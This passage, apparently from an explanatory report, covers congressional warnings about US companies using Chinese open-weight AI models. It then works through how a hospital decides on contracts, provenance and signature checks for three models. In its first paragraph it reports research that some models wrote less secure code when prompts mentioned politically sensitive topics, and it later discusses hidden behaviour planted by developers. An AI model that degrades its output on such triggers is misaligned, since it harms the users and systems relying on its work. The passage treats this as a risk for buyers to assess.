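The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairmen's report cites researchers who found that some of the models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.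 The chairmen accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure.

Airbnb responds that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved US providers, which keep its data separate, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The committees agree that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The Chinese Embassy objects to politicising trade and technology. In July, US technology companies including Nvidia, Palantir and Meta signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Chow, *Nvidia, Palantir,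 Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, 2026). The head of a trade group for smaller companies said a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of firms, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

Many of these companies build or use open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), opposes a ban for a different reason. Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he thinks American businesses' use of the open models is irrelevant to that danger.

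The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company can keep running a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but one that is built into a larger system could take six months. DoorDash had no contract to end, so that delay would come from its own engineering.

The worry about hidden behaviour is harder to answer, because neither a signature nor a local server rules out such behaviour. The same worry applies to any model whose training outsiders can't inspect, including American ones, so the chairmen's case depends on how likely one thinks it is that a Chinese developer would plant hidden behaviour or that a government would demand it. Hospital D has to judge that likelihood itself and write its conclusion into its verification policy.

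D can apply a rule about a model's origin only if it knows that origin. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials" for buyers, and the Trump administration has discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Either measure would rely on the seller's honesty. A customer who can only send requests to a model over the internet can't examine its weights, but can ask for a contract in which the seller names the base model, promises to announce any change and accepts liability for a false answer.

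### Hospital D's decision for three models

D can decide whether it needs a contract by asking three questions about each model:

1. If the model fails, can staff notice and correct the mistake before it harms anyone?
2. Does D need anything that it can't get publicly, such as confidential test results, guaranteed repairs or compensation?
3. Is there an identifiable organisation that can provide it?

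D does not need a contract if staff can catch the model's mistakes and D needs nothing more. If D needs something more that nobody can provide, it should not use the model for that task.

D wants to use Lab A's original open model to sort staff emails about room bookings. The risk is low, since a mistake would be a nuisance that staff could correct, and D could switch to another model within days. D therefore needs no contract. It still runs the full check when the file arrives, because a tampered-with file could attack the hospital's network even if the task is harmless. D also has to look for withdrawal notices itself, as Lab A won't notify it.

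D wants to summarise patients' letters with a small version of B's medical model, published by C, a volunteer D doesn't know. A summary could give the wrong drug dose, and busy staff might not compare every summary with its letter. D wants guaranteed repairs and B's full test results, which C cannot provide. D should therefore make a contract with B and ask B to quantise the model, test the result and sign it. If B refuses, D can rebuild C's file from B's signed model, but must then do all the testing itself and require staff to check every dose against the letter. If D can't rebuild the file, it should refuse to use C's version.

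D wants a diagnostic model that looks for signs of cancer in scans. A missed tumour may go unnoticed for months, so D needs a contract with the manufacturer before using the model on patients. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to products under the EU's medical-device rules, which have their own requirements for risk management, IT security and conformity assessment. D should ask for the evidence behind the conformity assessment and the digest of the model version assessed. The contract should also require prompt warnings, notice before any change to the model, and support for as long as D plans to use it.

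These checks remain:

| Check | Sorting emails | Summarising letters, with B's contract | Diagnosis, with the manufacturer's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, signer's name and every digest | On arrival | On arrival | On arrival and after every update |
| Origin of the base model | Lab A's signature | B's provenance, and an audit if necessary | The manufacturer's written statement and any signed provenance |
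| D's own tests | A few sample emails | Real letters, especially drug doses | Scans from D's own patients and machines |
| Warnings | D searches for them | B sends them, and D also searches | The manufacturer sends them, and D also searches |
| Match with the assessed version | Not needed | The digest B tested | The digest in the conformity assessment |

Matching the assessed version matters most for diagnosis. If the manufacturer sends an update with a different digest, D should keep running the old version until the manufacturer shows that the assessment also covers the new one. If the update fixes a dangerous fault, D may have to stop using the software in the meantime and have doctors read the scans without it.
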